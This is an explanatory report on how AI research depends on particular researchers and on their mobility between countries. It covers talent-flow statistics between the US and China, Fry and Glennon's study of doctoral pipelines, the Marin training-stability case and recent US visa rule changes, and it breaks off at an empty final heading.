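# How AI Research Depends on Individual Researchers and Their Freedom to Move Between Countries

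## What it means for AI research to depend on particular people

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, train and test computer systems that can write, program, solve mathematical problems and do other tasks that used to need a person. A small pool of specialists does the most advanced research, and many of them work outside the country where they grew up. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) followed 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates at top US universities between 2014 and 2018, and just over half had taken their first degree abroad. Many such graduates join frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, which train AI models at or near the best current level.

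A visa refusal or a resignation therefore changes who does the research and where. It may also change how fast the research moves, but that is harder to tell and depends on what else the work needs and who or what could replace the missing person.

### Inputs and stages

Fry and Glennon list three inputs that frontier AI needs: computing power ("compute"), large datasets and skilled researchers. Economists add a fourth, the stock of methods already discovered. In the model that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that stock can make the next discovery easier, or harder if the easy ones have already been made. They also divide compute by use into testing ideas, running AI research assistants and training the final model. By one estimate they cite, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final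 training runs only 10%.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) points out that any number of labs can use the same dataset at once without using it up. The same is true of a published method, but a researcher can be in only one place at a time and can decide to leave.

How much output a lab loses when a researcher leaves depends partly on how much compute it has. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the relation between researchers and research compute with one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ). When σ is above 1, a lab short of people can largely make do with more compute, but when it is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other. At the extreme, σ = 0, a lab with ten researchers and enough chips to keep eight of them busy loses no output if one leaves. If the same lab had enough chips for twenty, the departure would reduce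 its output by a tenth. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the existing attempt to produce one as inconclusive.

A research project has five stages: choosing a question, designing an experiment that could answer it, building the experiment (mostly writing and debugging code, and collecting data), running it, and interpreting the results, which usually raises the next question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same sequence, but includes building in design. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty narrower tasks, including monitoring a training run and recovering one that is failing. Researchers often use "taste" to mean skill at the first and last stages. A plainer name is "research direction", which means choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort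 and judging what the results mean.

### Dependence as lost progress

Dependence is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. It is the progress that a lab, a country or the world would lose if a person or group were absent, counted until someone or something replaces them. A scientist who publishes a famous result two weeks before a competitor would have found it has, on this measure, given the world two weeks. As a rough rule:

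**lost progress ≈ fall in research speed × replacement time**

Suppose a researcher makes her lab's programme 10% faster than it would be without her. If she leaves and the lab takes six months to find a successor and bring that person up to her level, the programme runs at its ordinary pace during that time instead of 1.1 times that pace. It loses 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months of ordinary progress, or about eighteen days. Suppose a colleague adds only 2%, but he looks after a system that nobody else understands, and replacing him would take three years. Losing him would set the programme back slightly more, by 0.02 × 36 = 0.72 months.

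The rule assumes that speed drops and recovers instantly. If the successor improves steadily over the six months, the loss is nearer 0.3 months; if senior colleagues spend those months interviewing and teaching, it is higher. Adding up individual losses can also badly underestimate the effect of losing a group. If two engineers can cover for each other, losing one slows the work only a little, but losing both slows it a great deal. This matters for migration because a single immigration rule can remove a whole group.

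If the researcher instead joins a rival, her old lab still loses 0.6 months. But if she speeds up the rival by the same 10%, the field as a whole loses little more than the weeks she spent changing jobs. The field could gain if the rival has more compute for her to use, or lose more if the rival already has three people who do what she does.

| What she does | The lab | The country | The world |
|---|---|---|---|
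| Joins a rival in the same country | Loses 0.6 months | Little change | Little change |
| Joins a lab abroad | Loses 0.6 months | Loses; the other country gains | Little change, unless her work goes better or worse there |
| Gives up research | Loses 0.6 months | Loses | Loses |
| Never gets the visa and works at home | Loses whatever she would have added over the next-best hire | Loses the same; her home country keeps her | Loses only the gap between what she does at home and what she would have done at the lab |

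Replacing a researcher can also take much longer for the field than for a lab. A lab can fill a vacancy in six months by hiring from a competitor, but the competitor then has a vacancy of its own. The field replaces the researcher only when a newcomer has learned the work, and a doctorate alone takes years.

### Another person, a record or a machine

Replacing a researcher can take less time if another person can do the work, a record explains how to do it, or a machine can do it. How useful a record is depends on the kind of knowledge. Codified knowledge is recorded in papers, code, logs, manuals or tools that others can use without its author. Tacit knowledge is skill that people use but have not written down, and they usually learn it by working with someone who has it.

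AI research depends on particular people in everyday tasks such as recognising why a training run has become unstable. While a model trains, a number called the loss measures how badly it predicts its data. The loss should fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it jumps. Some of these "loss spikes" pass within a few steps and others ruin the run, so someone has to decide which kind has occurred.

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, ran into this problem in the summer of 2025 while training a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its team published a detailed account. They saw many more spikes than on their earlier, smaller model. When they asked around, some people said the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team had noticed that an unusually large gradient, the signal used to adjust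 the model at each step, often came before a spike, so they put a tighter limit on gradients. That didn't stop the spikes, so they limited the size of the adjustments themselves and, on a tip from researcher Luca Soldaini, added a filter that skips suspicious steps. After 80,000 steps, these measures were not enough. The team rebuilt the internal state of the optimizer, the procedure that makes the adjustments, and then tried a different optimizer, but the run still went bad.

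The spikes disappeared after Marin's team added QK-Norm, a change to the model's design that rescales some of the quantities inside its attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another). Other teams, including Google DeepMind's, had already reported that QK-Norm helps with this problem. Marin's team had considered using it from the start but left it out because their smaller model and an early trial of a larger one had both been stable without it, a decision they put down to "some hubris". The codified knowledge was public, but the team lacked the judgement that it applied to their own run until they nearly lost the run.

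Engineers have turned parts of this judgement into rules. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, scores how abnormal the current loss is compared with its recent history and flags a spike when the score passes 5. *COPUS* (2026) describes recent work that separates narrow spikes, which recover on their own, from wide ones, which trigger an automatic return to an earlier saved copy of the model, a decision that once needed an experienced person.

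These rules don't always apply to other training runs, though. Marin's team found large gradients a useful warning, but gradient size gave little warning on the *K2-Horizon* runs. Methods for stabilising training can also work without identifying what causes loss spikes, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026). A lab that inherits such a method won't learn from it what causes the spikes, and will want someone with experience when the method fails.

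### The US visa route

When the replacement comes from abroad, part of the time it takes to replace a researcher depends on immigration law. In the United States the usual way in is the F-1 student visa, which has no annual limit. After graduation, Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets students work for a year on that visa, and those with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can add two more years. After that the researcher needs an employer to sponsor a work visa, usually the H-1B, which is for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree. Companies compete for 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, 20,000 of them for people with a master's degree or higher, while universities and research nonprofits are exempt from the cap. Peak and O'Brien (2025) explain in *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee rule* that the employer must first have the Labor Department certify the details of the job.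 The form for this, the labor condition application, shows that the employer intends to hire someone, not that it has hired them. The O-1, for people of extraordinary ability, has no annual cap, but few new graduates have the record to qualify. The last step is permanent residence, the "green card", which lets the holder stay and change jobs without a new visa. The government has altered or tried to alter several of these steps since 2025. One of the changes, a $70,000 fee on OPT, was still a proposal in November 2026, when Alonso (2026) reported the colleges' objections in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*.

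Luck has played a large part in this. Fry and Glennon put the chance of selection in the H-1B lottery at around 42% in the 2022 fiscal year. At those odds, a graduate with three years of OPT, and so three draws, had about a four-in-five chance of being selected. A company hiring directly from overseas had no OPT period to fall back on. If its candidate lost the draw, it could wait a year, find another visa or choose someone else. Peak and O'Brien note that the random draw also lets economists compare winners with similar applicants who lost, which comes close to showing what would have happened to the winners otherwise.

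### Why headcounts, citations and pay fall short

Headcount is the most common measure of dependence, but it cannot show the value of a particular person because it treats everyone as interchangeable. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), for example, measures research labour as the number of people in relevant occupations, on the argument that each scientist produces ideas at a constant rate. This may be adequate for studying long-run trends. Cunningham and colleagues point out a further problem with company staff totals, which is that the number of employees need not rise and fall with the number of researchers.

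A small team can be efficient or fragile, and you can't tell which from its size alone. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) recounts that on most days one person kept the Marin run going, while large model releases typically have hundreds of authors. The project logged every step, so a successor would have had a full record to work from; without it, relying on one person would have been alarming.

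Hours worked are a similarly misleading measure of how much research depends on someone. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this took little time compared with coding and debugging. AI coding tools have surely changed the balance of hours since then, but the mismatch between time and importance is likely to remain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a reason for this. It models research tasks as complements, so weakness at one task limits the output of all the others. If only one person can do such a task, they matter far more than you would guess from the hours they spend on it.

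Citations measure how much others have used past work, but not how soon somebody else would have produced it. They also spread credit across very long author lists, and work that a lab doesn't publish gets no citations.

Pay has the best theoretical case of the three. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab spends its money efficiently, the share of spending that goes to an input equals the percentage rise in research effort from having 1% more of it. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. If the same share applies to the whole research budget, a lab that lost 1% of its research labour would lose about a third of 1% of its research effort. This holds only for small changes in labour of average quality, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of losing a specific person.

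Individual pay at the top is large, and Fry and Glennon compare what leading AI scientists negotiate with the earnings of elite athletes. Pay should be better evidence of how much AI research depends on a person, but such an offer reflects what she is worth to one lab competing with others, including the value of keeping her away from them. Two labs could each have good reason to pay a fortune for the researcher in the table's first row, even though her move leaves the world's progress about where it was.

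## Where AI researchers train and how they reach the leading labs

Labs rarely publish staff lists with degrees and past employers, so people who want to know where AI researchers come from usually count paper authors instead. Most of these counts use papers from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's most selective meetings.

### Where conference authors study and work

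The largest of these counts is *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment think tank. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 conference, and Ma and Yang traced about 40% of those authors from first degree to current employer. The Greek news report *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (InfoCom, 2026) gives the exact number as 10,280. The career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own details. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI coding tools helped to process the data and people checked the results.

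| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of authors working there, 2022 | 27% | 46% |
| Share of authors working there, 2025 | 41% | 34% |
| Share of authors with a first degree from there, 2025 | 57% | 13% |
| Share of those graduates who work there (retention), 2025 | 69% | 89% |
| Net gain or loss of researchers, 2025 sample | −1,729 | +2,145 |

"Chinese-origin" here means that the researcher's first degree is from China. Fry and Glennon use the same kind of proxy for their doctoral graduates and tested it on those who answered a survey. It correctly labelled 98% of the natives but only 81% of the immigrants, because the other 19% had moved to the United States before their first degree. Counts based on first degrees therefore overstate how many researchers the United States produces from its own population.

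China's share of the workforce grew because more researchers stayed at home (retention rose from 57% in 2022 to 69%) and because the share of all authors with a Chinese first degree rose from 46% to 57%. Either change alone would have lifted China's share by about six points, so The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* explained only about half of the rise when it credited researchers choosing to stay. Ma and Yang think retention probably rose because China's AI industry has more jobs to offer and because US visa rules have become tighter, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering.

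The United States depends on foreign-trained researchers far more than China does. If 13% of authors took their first degree in the United States and 89% of those still work there, those who stayed make up about 12% of all authors, or a third of the 34% who work in the country. The other two-thirds took their first degree abroad. The same calculation for China gives 39% out of 41%, so nearly everyone in the sample who works in China also took their first degree there. A ban on all movement between countries would cut off the source of most US-based authors but very few of those based in China.

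The United States almost certainly had more NeurIPS authors in 2025 than in 2022, even though its share fell from 46% to 34% as China's rose, because the number of papers more than doubled. The number of Chinese-origin authors working outside China must also have grown, since their share of all authors fell only from about 20% to 18%. Among researchers working in the United States, the share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points.

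### How the sampling changed

Ma and Yang took over a series from MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo (2019) grouped NeurIPS 2018 authors by country of origin. Citing that analysis, MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the number of authors with Chinese first degrees grew from about 100 in 2009 (14% of the total) to nearly 1,000 in 2018 (a quarter). MacroPolo published the 2022 edition of the series as *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

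Tracing careers was slow and expensive, so MacroPolo drew a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors for that edition, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. A sample that small is noisy, particularly because co-authors often work in the same place. In the worst case, where each paper's authors all work in one country, the sample amounts to 186 independent observations and the margin of error on the US share of 46% is about seven points. The US share then fell by twelve points, which chance in the 2022 sample is unlikely to explain.

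The 2025 sample has over 10,000 people and so very little random error, but it includes only authors whose full careers Ma and Yang could trace, and they may differ from the rest. China's lead in the sample was 6.4 points. If the United States led by more than about four points among the 60% of authors outside the sample, it would still be ahead overall. There's no particular reason to think it does, but the evidence for the long-run trend towards China is stronger than the evidence that China is now ahead.

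A separate analysis by *The Economist* gives some idea of how much the choice of sample matters. It examined over 4,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors and found that 51% were of Chinese origin, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese account of the analysis. That share is six points below Ma and Yang's figure, a bigger gap than chance would easily produce in samples of this size. The two analyses have nearly the same retention figures, at 68% and 69%. Both also show the Chinese-origin share rising. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing the same *Economist* data, reports an increase from 29% in 2019 to half in 2025.

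### What the 30:1 ratio counts

Ma and Yang also put the balance of talent flows between the United States and China at 30:1, down from 46:1 in 2022. The ratio compares the number of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States with the number of US-origin researchers working in China, so it doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers leave for the United States for each one who returns. Someone who takes a first degree in Beijing, earns a doctorate in the United States and then goes back to China isn't counted on either side. Yang Zhilin took that route. According to InfoCom, he earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before returning to China and co-founding the AI company Moonshot AI.

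A handful of people can also change the ratio substantially. About 1,800 of the Chinese-origin authors in the 2025 sample work outside China, in the US or elsewhere, so a ratio of 30:1 implies at most about 60 US-origin authors in China. The same calculation for 2022, with a sample of 867, gives no more than three or four. If there were three, one more would have made the ratio about 35:1 instead of 46:1, so the apparent fall to 30:1 is weak evidence that the exchange has become more balanced.

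The net gains and losses in the table match, to within rounding, the number of authors working in a country minus the number who took a first degree there. They do not measure a single year's migration, since a researcher who moved to California in 2005 counts the same as one who moved in 2025. Finding out whether particular people stay requires following them over time, as *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) did for 100 Chinese-origin researchers.

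### Conference authors and lab staff

NeurIPS authors and frontier lab researchers are overlapping but different groups. Frontier labs keep much of their best work private, and a company that publishes less will fall in a ranking of authors even if nobody leaves it. Google ranked first in the 2022 edition. By 2025, Stan reports, Peking University and Tsinghua University ranked first and second, and South Korea's KAIST ranked third. The change may partly reflect the growth of Asian universities and partly American companies publishing less, but a count of authors cannot separate the two.

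Counting researchers by their conference papers also misses some of the skills that labs need most. An engineer who can fix a failing training run may never write a paper, while a student can be counted after a single good project. The data company Digital Science estimates that 47% of China's leading AI researchers are still students, compared with 30% in Western countries, according to VnEconomy. If that is right, a headcount overstates the experience of China's current research workforce, though many of those students will be experienced researchers in a few years.

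### From a doctorate to a company job

Author counts also don't show how a student from Beijing or Mumbai ends up at a company in California. Fry and Glennon reconstruct the route for their 1,757 graduates, using career histories, publication records, surveys and five interviews. A fifth of these graduates took their first degree in China and 8% in India. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that nearly half of all people who earn AI-relevant doctorates in the United States are not US citizens.

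Fry and Glennon use Ji Lin's career to illustrate the full route from training to a leading lab. He earned his first degree in China and his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), under the Chinese-born professor Song Han. He worked with companies while he was a student, then joined Nvidia and later OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4.

To see how common this pattern is, Fry and Glennon compare students who took a first degree in the United States with 522 students from low- and middle-income Asian countries. We call the 522 students "the China–India group" because 96% of them came from those two countries. The comparison adjusts for university, department, graduation year, and the student's publications and industry work before the doctorate. The estimates for advisers and jobs also adjust for the adviser's standing and company ties.

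| Stage | Outcome | Average, all students | China–India group compared with students with US first degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Adviser's first degree is from a low- or middle-income Asian country | 15% | +12 points |
| Internship | Any company internship during the doctorate | 39% | +22 points |
| Internship | Internship at a top employer | 25% | +14 points |
| Job | First job in industry | 58% | +16 points |
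| Job | First job at a top employer | 36% | +18 points |

Students' ties to advisers seem to be based on a particular country rather than on Asia in general. The China–India group were about five percentage points less likely than students with US first degrees to have an adviser from one of the other countries on the Asian list. Part of the explanation seems to be that a professor who studied in the same country as an applicant can tell what the applicant's grades mean, while an American admissions committee may struggle to interpret a transcript from a university it doesn't know. Immigrant students were also more likely to tell Fry and Glennon that they knew their adviser before starting (60%, compared with 45% of natives). Only 14% of students and 10% of advisers completed the surveys, so these answers are suggestive at best.

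Advisers then help some of the students find internships. In the survey, 27% of the China–India group reported that their adviser had arranged one, against 5% of natives. In the career data, students in the group were more likely to have an internship if their adviser had written papers with company researchers, while for students with US first degrees the connection was too weak to distinguish from chance. However, advisers' company ties explain very little of the overall gap in internships, since accounting for them reduces it only from 22 points to 21. The China–India group also arrived with stronger ambitions to work in industry, which could explain some of the rest.

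Internships account for more of the difference in jobs. When Fry and Glennon compare students with the same record of top internships, the China–India group's advantage in getting a first job at a top employer shrinks from 18 points to 8. A top internship is associated with a 75-point higher chance of such a job. That estimate looks too high. It would mean that roughly nine in ten interns at top employers started their careers at one, and that only about a third of the people these employers hired had not interned at one. But Fry and Glennon also report that, among people who got such jobs, 39% of the China–India group and half of everyone else had done no internship beforehand. Internships clearly matter for hiring, but the size of the link is doubtful.

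The study's "top employer" category is also broad. Its 22 companies come from the largest technology firms and from 2018 rankings of good places to work, and they include Disney, Airbnb and Wells Fargo as well as Google and Facebook. OpenAI is not on the list, and Anthropic did not yet exist. The study is therefore good evidence about how foreign students reached large American companies between 2014 and 2018, but less direct evidence about frontier labs today.

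### Which links could break

Fry and Glennon state that none of their findings are causal, so a student without an internship or a particular adviser might still have got the job. Companies may choose interns they would have hired anyway, and the students also differ. For example, the China–India group had published an average of 8.3 papers by graduation, compared with 4.4 for natives.

The effect of refusing someone a visa or work authorisation doesn't depend on any of these correlations. A student who cannot get a visa cannot do a doctorate in the United States, and a graduate without work authorisation cannot take a job there. About 95% of the China–India group stayed in the country for their first job after the doctorate, so nearly all of them needed some legal way to work there. The study cannot show how much research American companies would lose if fewer such people came, since universities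 would offer some of the places to other applicants.

Visa rules may also affect which jobs people choose. One former student told Fry and Glennon that a postdoctoral position, a temporary research job after the doctorate, was much riskier for a foreigner: "if you use up your OPT, you're then screwed." A large company with immigration lawyers looks safer. Some foreign graduates may therefore go into industry because of visa rules, and more generous rules could lead more of them to stay in universities.

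The other links are hard to measure, but policy changes could easily damage them. Limits on hiring foreign professors would leave universities with fewer people able to judge applicants from those professors' countries. Universities might then admit fewer of these applicants, or admit the same ones but give them different advisers. Cuts to joint research between universities and companies would probably do the most harm outside the ten highest-ranked universities and outside computer science departments, where students rely more on an adviser's contacts. Companies already recruit directly at the leading computer science departments.

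### What is known about the labs themselves

The same data include early figures for Google and Facebook (now Meta). Of the 127 people who went to Google first, 68% had taken their first degree abroad, and 45% belonged to the China–India group. For the 66 who went to Facebook first, the figures were 67% and 55%. These figures cover new doctoral hires rather than whole research teams, but the shares with first degrees from abroad are close to the two-thirds that Ma and Yang's numbers imply for US-based conference authors.

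The most widely repeated estimates for more recent staff come from *The Economist*. As VnEconomy reports them, half of the people in Meta's superintelligence lab are Chinese, and about 15% of the team that developed GPT-5 at OpenAI have degrees from China. A Chinese citizen who studied only in the United States would count towards the Meta figure but not the OpenAI one, so the two figures don't show how much more one lab relies on Chinese researchers than the other. VnEconomy gives no method for either estimate, and it credits *The Economist*'s analysis of conference authors to MacroPolo, whose series had by then passed to Carnegie, so the details deserve some caution.

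The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes Meta's AI division as heavily reliant on Chinese researchers even before the company began recruiting for its new lab. Fry and Glennon note that the new lab's first 11 star hires were all immigrants. Chinese labs draw much less on people with experience abroad. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China.

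The Star also quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who describes a possible wider crackdown on Chinese researchers as a threat to American companies' lead in AI. A rule that removed half of a lab's researchers at once would do great damage, since they could no longer cover for one another, but one that only slowed new arrivals might do much less harm if the lab could easily hire others instead. Data on where a lab's staff went to university doesn't show how easily it could do so.

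## How US visa rules changed hiring at AI labs

Since September 2025, the US government has changed, or tried to change, nearly every step between a foreign student's first visa and a permanent job at an American lab. Some of the changes are in force, courts have blocked others, and several are still proposals.

| Rule | Whom it affects | Latest position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee (September 2025) | Employers hiring people who are outside the United States | Courts have blocked it; the government is appealing |
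| Weighted H-1B selection (December 2025) | Everyone in the annual draw; better-paid candidates get better odds | In force |
| Higher minimum wages for H-1B jobs (March 2026) | All H-1B employers | Proposal |
| $103,265 H-1B fee (August 2026) | Companies subject to the cap, including those hiring US graduates | Proposal |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Foreign students, especially doctoral students | A court blocked it the day before it was due to start |
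| Limits on internships during a degree (August 2026) | Foreign students | Guidance has tightened; some universities have paused approvals |
| Fee for Optional Practical Training (OPT) | Foreign graduates in their first jobs | Proposal |
| End of the 60-day grace period | H-1B workers who lose their jobs | Proposal |

### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 with new H-1B petitions. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports that the fee at first seemed to cover every new petition, but that a month later US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides petitions, explained that it covered only people outside the country. A company could still renew a worker's H-1B, or move a graduate from a student visa to an H-1B, without paying the fee.

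Most people AI companies sponsor probably fell under that exemption. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that nearly 80% of new H-1B holders in AI had finished their education at an American university, compared with 52% of all new H-1B holders. A university that wanted to bring in a researcher from abroad could still have to pay the fee, even though universities are exempt from the H-1B cap.

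Courts disagreed about whether the president could impose the $100,000 H-1B fee. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., upheld it as part of the president's power to restrict entry to the country. The challengers, including the US Chamber of Commerce, appealed, and the appeals court agreed to expedite the case because the annual H-1B registration was due in March (Fu, 2026, *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked In Federal Appeals Court*). On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled against the fee in a case brought by 20 states. He found that it was a tax and that Congress had never given the president power to impose it.

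After that ruling, the government kept collecting the fee under a temporary stay until 24 July, when the First Circuit appeals court refused a longer one, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). The judges wanted clear evidence that Congress had authorised such a charge, and Hindustan Times' *US court rejects Trump administration bid to revive $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (2026) quotes their complaint that the government had not explained why it didn't need such evidence. Trump still extended the fee for another year in September. On 30 September, a judge in a third case issued an injunction against it on procedural grounds, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) suspended collection. The fee was still blocked on 4 December, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). Because federal courts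 disagree, the Supreme Court may have to decide.

While the fee applied, employers almost stopped filing H-1B petitions through US consulates, the route that triggered it. Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* cites government statistics showing that these petitions were 91% lower from September 2025 to May 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. Some employers may only have been waiting for the courts, but a fall that large is hard to explain without the fee. Even so, USCIS received enough petitions to fill all 85,000 places for the 2027 fiscal year, so the fee seems to have changed who got companies' new H-1Bs far more than how many people got one.

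### The $103,265 fee

In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement that would affect many more AI hires. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add $103,265 to every petition that counts against the cap, whether the worker is abroad or already in the United States. A lab hiring a new doctoral graduate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have to pay the fee. *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee* (McKenzie, 2026) explains that universities and nonprofit and government research organisations would be exempt.

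The employer would pay the fee when filing the petition, so a company that was not selected in the visa lottery would not owe it. But the proposal includes no refund if USCIS denies the petition, and the worker could leave for a competitor soon after arriving.

DHS arrived at the proposed $103,000 H-1B fee by dividing about $8.8 billion a year in immigration costs by 85,000 visas. The law lets immigration agencies charge enough to recover the cost of their services. DHS reads that to include work by the departments of Justice, State and Labor, which AIP calls a novel interpretation. Elizabeth Ricci, an immigration lawyer quoted in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H-1B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026), thinks this fee has a better chance in court than the old one because DHS is using its own fee-setting power and the normal rulemaking procedure. She also argues that the fee can't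 both raise the intended money and steer employers towards American workers, because it raises money only if employers keep paying for H-1B visas.

DHS argues that demand would still fill every place. That is plausible at first, because employers submitted 211,600 registrations for the 2027 allocation, and about 60% of that demand would have to disappear before a place went unused. The comment period closed in September 2026, and by early December DHS had not issued a final rule.

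### Weighted selection

Until 2026 every candidate in the H-1B draw had the same odds. The new system, first used for the 2027 allocation, gives candidates more entries for higher wage offers, from one at Level I to four at Level IV. The Labor Department sets the four wage levels for each occupation and area. Level I currently starts at the 17th percentile of local pay for the occupation, Level II at the 34th, Level III at the 50th and Level IV at the 67th.

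Consider a researcher whom a frontier lab has offered $400,000, well inside Level IV, and a new graduate whose start-up is offering a Level I wage. Four entries don't make the researcher four times as likely to win, because she can only win once and any further entries drawn in her name are wasted. If x is the chance that a single entry misses, a candidate with k entries misses with probability xᵏ. The value of x depends on how many candidates there are at each level. Suppose that 30% of the 211,600 registrations were at Level I, 45% at Level II, 15% at Level III and 10% at Level IV, and that the government selected exactly 85,000. About 59.8% of candidates would then miss out, so:

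**0.30x + 0.45x² + 0.15x³ + 0.10x⁴ = 0.598**

This gives x ≈ 0.768.

| | Lab researcher, Level IV | Start-up graduate, Level I |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw, 343,981 registrations (the year before) | 25% | 25% |
| Random draw, 211,600 registrations | 40% | 40% |
| Weighted draw, 211,600 registrations | 65% | 23% |
| At least one win in three such weighted draws | 96% | 55% |

The mix of levels is an assumption. If half of the candidates were at the top two levels, split evenly, and only 15% were at Level I, the odds would be about 56% for the researcher and 19% for the graduate. With either mix, the researcher is roughly three times as likely to win. The example also leaves out the separate draw for holders of US graduate degrees. The graduate's odds are not much worse than in the year before, because so many employers did not register. If registrations recover, the odds at Level I will fall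 well below what they were under the random draw.

A candidate's level depends on how the offer compares with pay in the same occupation, which makes the rule less effective at finding AI talent. In *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, Kraus (2025) gives the example of a mid-career event planner who earns more than most event planners and therefore outranks an early-career AI engineer with a higher salary. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the change would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3%.

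The Labor Department's March 2026 proposal would raise the four wage thresholds to the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th percentiles. An engineer paid at the 60th percentile would drop from three lottery entries to two, and many entry-level offers would be too low for an employer to sponsor. The best-paid lab researchers would keep their four entries.

### Ranking everyone by pay

The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, wants the government to replace the H-1B lottery with a ranking by salary, so that the highest-paid applicants get visas first. It simulated how this would have worked in fiscal year 2024. It identified 1,043 new H-1B holders in AI, who made up 1.1% of approvals. It counted 811 by job title and 232 because they held technical jobs at small AI companies.

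The analysts had detailed wages only for the winners of the draw. Because the draw was random, the winners were a fair sample of everyone who had entered, so the analysts rebuilt the full pool by sampling from them repeatedly. They then picked the entrants with the highest wages. Averaged over 200 runs, selecting by wage raised the number of AI workers to 3,330, or 3.9% of the total, and their average wage from $150,000 to $169,000.

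The weighted system can't be expected to produce this tripling, because the gain comes from comparing AI engineers with people in lower-paid occupations, and wage levels mostly remove that comparison. The simulation also assumes that employers would have applied for the same people at the same wages. Because the average wage is $150,000, most of these people are probably engineers at ordinary technology companies, so the result is better evidence about the supply of AI engineers in general than about research teams at frontier labs.

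### Student visas, the O-1 and green cards

Several other changes apply before a graduate enters the H-1B draw. In August 2026 the government narrowed Curricular Practical Training, the permission that lets foreign students do internships during a degree. A university can now approve an internship only if every student on the course must do one to graduate. According to Forum Together, Harvard and MIT are among the universities that have paused some approvals. This could greatly affect labs, which find many of their recruits through internships.

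The proposed OPT fee would affect graduates next. Reports in August put it at about $100,000, and by November the figure was $70,000. An employer that paid both the OPT fee and the $103,265 fee would spend $173,265 on one graduate, and it would have to pay the OPT fee before knowing whether the graduate would ever get an H-1B.

Foreign students can currently stay in the US until they finish their course. The rule on student stays would have limited them to four years and required them to apply for any extension. Doctorates usually take longer than that. Pabian Law (2026) reports that a court blocked the rule on 14 September 2026, one day before it was due to take effect. Kraus cites a survey of foreign students who planned to do a US doctorate and stay in the country afterwards. Under such a rule, 18% said they would definitely not have come, and another 31% said they probably would not have.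 Survey answers don't always match what people do, but these are the students whom labs later recruit.

H-1B workers could also find it riskier to join a young company if a proposed DHS rule takes effect. They now have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country, and the proposal would end that period. A researcher would then have good reason to choose a large lab over a start-up with a year's funding.

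None of the changes that Forum Together lists affects the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, and the H-1B fees don't apply to it. Labs therefore have more reason to use it for researchers with strong records. Outsiders can't easily see how often they do, because the Labor Department's public files of employer applications don't cover the O-1.

Employers have barely reduced their sponsorship of green cards. The Department of Labor's *Permanent Employment Program Selected Statistics, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Q3* (2026) reports that applications for the first main stage were only 1.8% below the previous year's level, and about 120,000 were still pending. Meta received 2,900 of the wage rulings required for this process in the fiscal year through June, more than any other company (Department of Labor, 2026). These employers were still trying to keep their foreign staff, though green card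 plans take years, so a change of policy would be slow to appear in the figures. The government has added one faster route, the Gold Card, for people who can pay $1 million. Kraus notes that Indian and Chinese applicants might still wait years after paying, because of per-country limits on green cards.

### What the filings show

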